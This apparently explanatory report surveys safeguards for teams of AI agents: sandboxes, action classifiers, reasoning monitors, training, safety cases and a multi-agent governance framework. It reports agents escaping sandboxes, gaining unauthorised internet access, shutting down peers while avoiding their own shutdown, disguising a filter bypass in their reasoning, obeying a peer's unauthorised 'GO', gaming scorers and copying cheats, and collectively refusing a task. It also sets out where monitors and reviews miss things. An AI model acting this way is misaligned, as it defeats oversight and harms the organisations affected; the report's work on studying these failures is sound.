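Removing impossible tasks might have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but the next failure may have a cause nobody has thought of. A team therefore needs safeguards that still work when its developers have missed something. Martin, describing the 1,000-agent Fermat run, writes that no single layer of defence is enough to contain a team. Anthropic limited what the agents could reach, checked their actions in advance and reviewed them afterwards. OpenAI has been rebuilding its defences along similar lines since July.

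### What agents can reach

In the Fermat run, each agent worked on its own small virtual machine with no internet access. Its only outside connection was a gateway that passed the agent's requests to the model, the Git repository and the shared database. Anthropic also used separate machines because when 100 agents shared one, it often ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of those shared-machine runs.

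Isolation also protects agents from one another. IT之家's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a case that Anthropic disclosed in August. Anthropic had given several Mythos 5 agents math problems and accidentally let them share files, tools and a usage allowance. Some agents shut down others that were using the same resources, while trying to avoid being shut down themselves.

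Isolating agents requires securing every service they share. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandboxes through a shared package service, because that service could reach the internet. The first message board, in May, required no break-in, because the shared credential OpenAI had given the agents for installing software also let them leave files for one another.

OpenAI has since removed the package service from that research environment. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls, and it is not allowed to reach the internet indirectly through another service. OpenAI is also developing tools that use its own models to regularly attack these barriers and look for gaps.

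Such testing helps but cannot guarantee that the barriers will hold. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had also tested and validated the July sandbox. The agents escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about.

A barrier can also be missing by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had set up the tests incorrectly, so the models had real internet access.

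Better isolation would have prevented these four cases, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) partly attributes them to the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

### Checks before an action

In the Fermat run, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checked every command and file edit before it ran. The news site Forkast reports that the classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands and let through about 17% of overeager actions (those that went further than they should have). These figures give some idea of how well such a check works, but the two classifiers may differ.

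Suppose a team runs a million commands, of which 1,000 are overeager. A classifier with these error rates would stop about 830 of the overeager commands and miss 170. It would also block about 4,000 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be justified. A person reviewing every block would spend most of their time on false alarms.

People who are asked to approve each of an agent's actions may grow tired of checking them. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of the requests they saw, which Forkast takes as a sign of this fatigue, though most of those requests may have been harmless. Putting the agent in a sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%, which leaves people more time to check the rest.

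A second check helps only if it catches what the first one misses. In the example, a second classifier that also missed 17% of overeager actions would reduce the number that got through from 170 to about 29 if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. If both classifiers tended to miss the same actions, the number would stay close to 170. For this reason, Anderson recommends that monitors run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family.

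OpenAI has a similar check called auto-review, in which a second model examines actions that need extra permissions and can block them or ask the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. Since most of the agents' dangerous actions came in long sequences, a single early flag might have been enough to stop a run. But the agents in those transcripts did not face auto-review and had no reason to work around it. Many of them tried to fool the automatic scorer, so they might have behaved differently if a reviewer had been checking their actions.

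Checks on one agent at a time can also miss harm that is spread across several agents.

### Review afterwards

A separate monitor reviewed every action in the Fermat run after it happened. Martin concludes that the run suggests teams can achieve ambitious goals within carefully designed safety boundaries. However, the run was a fairly easy test of those boundaries. The agents were reproducing a result that Anthropic knew to be provable, and they had an approved way to share work, so they had less reason to look for a way out than OpenAI's agents did in July. It was also only one run, so it would be limited evidence even if it had been flawless.

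OpenAI relies heavily on monitors that read a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. It had these monitors before July but did not run them on the tests that led to the attack. It now requires them whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in a test. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

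OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour by studying the incident, so that estimate cannot show how well they would catch a new kind.

An alert also has to lead to action. In June, on-call staff let the test continue after an alert. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so uncertainty is no longer a reason to continue. Whether this rule would have stopped the June test depends on how OpenAI would have classified the alert. The company is now writing criteria for classifying alerts, which include unauthorised coordination between agents, and is deciding who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

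An agent's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor that trusts it. IT之家 describes a Mythos 5 agent that was told not to use the internet. After a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a web page, the agent tried again, and its reasoning described the second attempt as a harmless test of the connection. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and concluded that the agent had been looking for a way around the restriction.

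Anthropic's search for other unauthorised access shows that a large review can still overlook incidents. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it discovered that the scan had missed a set of runs with internet access. One of those runs contained a fourth incident, from January.

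Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding four out of four is compatible with a method that catches only about half of such incidents (one that catches 47% would find all four about 5% of the time). The four were also similar because they all came from tests built by the same partner, and a different kind of incident might be harder to find.

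### Training and instructions

OpenAI concluded from the July transcripts that its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with. One agent was going to run code on Hugging Face's system but paused when it recognised that its instructions did not cover this. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the message as permission ("GO authorization arrived!") and went ahead, although neither the user nor OpenAI had authorised anything.

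OpenAI is now building training exercises that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, including those from unverified channels. Other exercises teach agents to stay within their original task when they encounter exposed credentials or persuasive peers. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that look at how an agent completed a task. An agent can earn a reward for recognising that a task is broken and then asking for clarification or stopping, so it has less reason to keep trying riskier methods.

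GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its permitted target in the test described earlier, which is some sign of progress. But it differs from GPT-5.6 Sol in many ways, so the result cannot show which training helped.

Agents that distrust unapproved channels can still pick up bad examples from approved ones. In Vaid's experiments, agents copied cheats from their own team's record, often even cheats the system had rejected. Warnings worked well only before the system accepted the cheat. Rules for how the team works can prevent some other failures. For example, a team can label who owns each note in shared memory, appoint a lead or require agents to read their messages before acting, though Paliskara and colleagues found that the best remedy depends on the task.

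Instructions can make a large difference without new training. OpenAI found that the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions) of one of its products could cut models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, compared with the short, generic prompts it uses to test research models.

The July attack is therefore a poor guide to how often the same models would attack infrastructure in an ordinary product.

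The figure comes from experiments that OpenAI calls preliminary and that used only ExploitGym tasks. "Can fall" means that the drop may sometimes be smaller. The harness and the prompt changed together, so the experiments don't show which mattered more. OpenAI mentions ChatGPT's harness in one place and the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another, so it is not entirely clear what it compared.

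A ratio also does not give the number of agents that would still misbehave. If half of them attacked infrastructure with the short prompt, one in 200 would do so after a hundredfold reduction, enough to matter in a large team. Finally, the protection exists only where developers use it, and they often remove product safeguards to measure what a model can do, as OpenAI did in July.

### Do agents need hidden goals to be dangerous?

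A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a developer's models are safe enough to use. The developer could argue that current models have no lasting hidden goals. A model with such a goal might behave well in tests and wait for a chance to act on it, so good evidence that no model has one removes an important concern.

Anderson argues that a safety case cannot rest on this evidence alone. An agent with no lasting goal may still misbehave in a particular situation, such as when its task is impossible and its peers are cheating. The same situation can affect many agents at once. A harmful idea may spread from one agent to the next, or all the agents may come across the same material in a shared place such as a company's code repository.

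Agent failures can be harder to contain when they happen together. Suppose that each of 1,000 agents misbehaves on one day in 1,000. If they do so independently, about one agent misbehaves each day, and the chance of ten or more doing so on the same day is less than one in a million. If they respond to the same trigger, all 1,000 misbehave on the same day, about once every 1,000 days. The average is the same in both cases, but a security team that can handle one rogue agent a day may be unable to handle 1,000. Having the agents review one another's work would not help in that case, because the reviewers would be misbehaving too.

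Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, relies on safeguards as well as on the absence of hidden goals. It treats misalignment that shows up across all situations separately from misalignment that depends on the situation. Anthropic considers severe, undetected misalignment of the first kind very unlikely. For the second kind, it argues that the expected harm is low and that safeguards such as sandboxes, classifiers that block actions, reviews of code changes and monitoring after the fact would probably prevent a catastrophe.

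Anderson and Anthropic therefore disagree less than it first appears. Anderson calls the report generally thoughtful and its judgement of present risk broadly reasonable, and accepts that correlated failures are less dangerous than agents that secretly plot together. But Anderson thinks Anthropic underestimates how widely a failure could spread among agents doing critical work, and expects many of the report's arguments to weaken as models become more capable and train more with other agents.

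Anthropic partly concedes this, listing among the limitations of its argument the possibility that some situation-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It also raised its overall rating for this category of risk from "very low" to "low". IT之家 reports that Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty about how models behave in cybersecurity work.

The *Risk Report* also describes an example of the kind of spread that worries Anderson. According to IT之家, Anthropic had several agents look for training data that could make a model misbehave and that human reviewers would probably not flag. One agent wrote in their shared notebook that it was uncomfortable with evading safety monitoring, and the others then also refused the task. A person discovered this after three days because the work was going slowly.

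The agents changed their behavior together, through an approved channel, and apparently nobody noticed for days. Refusing such a task is not catastrophic, and some people might prefer it, but Anthropic called the episode worrying and warned that the same pattern could cause more serious problems if it became widespread.

Anthropic's rating seems defensible on present evidence, because the known incidents caused limited harm and Anthropic has several layers of safeguards. But Anderson has the better argument about what a future safety case needs. A developer would have to test its safeguards against a correlated failure to support the claim that they would contain one, for example by giving many agents in a sealed environment the same trigger and checking whether the monitors still work. Anthropic itself wrote in August that very little is known about how agents behave in complex, real-world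 settings with many agents.

Outside scrutiny of the argument has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither. METR expects future reviews to have different terms.

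### Who answers for the whole

Every safeguard described so far assumes that one organisation controls the team. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) presents a framework for cases where no single organisation does. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, wrote the framework for the Australian government. It has three tiers, which depend on the rules that any two interacting agents are sure to share.

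| Tier | Who sets the rules | Why agents' owners trust one another | What one organisation can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | It knows where every agent comes from | Change or stop any part of the team |
| Federated | Several organisations, by agreement or through a mediator such as a marketplace | The agreement and shared infrastructure | Govern its own agents under the common rules |
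| Open | No central authority | They verify each interaction or do not trust at all | Restrict its own agents and check what others send |

An insurer, for example, might start with a team of its own agents that process claims. It moves to the federated tier if it joins a marketplace where repair garages also have agents, and to the open tier if its agents deal with unknown agents on the internet.

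A company can easily misjudge its tier. For example, a customer may send a personal AI agent to make a claim through a service built for human customers. The system then includes an agent that the company does not govern, though the company may have assumed that it controlled every agent involved.

Reid and colleagues find that four practices are difficult even within one organisation. Earlier sections described the difficulties with two of them, evaluation and attribution (tracing an outcome to the agents and people that caused it). The third is authorisation, which means ensuring that each agent has permission for what it does. An agent that creates helpers should generally give them only some of its own permissions, but helpers tend to assume that any request from another agent is legitimate. The fourth, oversight, is difficult because agents act faster than people can review their actions.

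Some of the advice for a single organisation comes from ordinary management. No agent should have more access than its job requires, and none should be able to both start and approve an important action. Other management tools do not work on agents, because the threat of dismissal does not deter them and a flaw in one copy is present in every other copy.

One of the main recommendations is to replace free-form messages between agents with forms. In one example, a contractor asks a company's assistant for a trip to Sydney, and the assistant passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive based at head office, so it books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. With a form that had required fields for the airport and class of travel, the booking agent would have seen the blanks and asked for the missing details.

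The insurer can require the agents in its own team to use such a form. It can also use different models for different jobs, check the final result against the customer's original request and save earlier states to return to. In the federated tier, it can't require a garage's agent to use a form or read the garage's logs unless the common rules allow it, so safeguards have to be part of the agreement. The members also have different interests, so some may gain by exploiting others.

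In the open tier, where there may be no agreement, Reid and colleagues recommend that the insurer start from distrust and contain and verify every interaction. It can keep its agents to a narrow set of tasks, or let them do more and rely on standards that other organisations have adopted voluntarily. Some safeguards, such as a common way to identify agents, need public infrastructure that no single company can supply. For these, the framework is meant to show policymakers which risks nobody can yet handle.

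The framework also calls for regular checks that the safeguards still work, and Anthropic's experience supports this. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which interprets the company's report for security specialists, mentions that a classifier for chemical and biological risks had an eleven-month gap, which Anthropic did not notice at the time.

Reid and colleagues based their advice on published research and conversations with companies, and they leave each organisation to choose safeguards that suit its risks. They do not claim to have tested whether following the framework reduces failures. The companies they consulted had rarely set up agents to coordinate with one another, even internally, so little practical experience yet supports the advice for the federated and open tiers.
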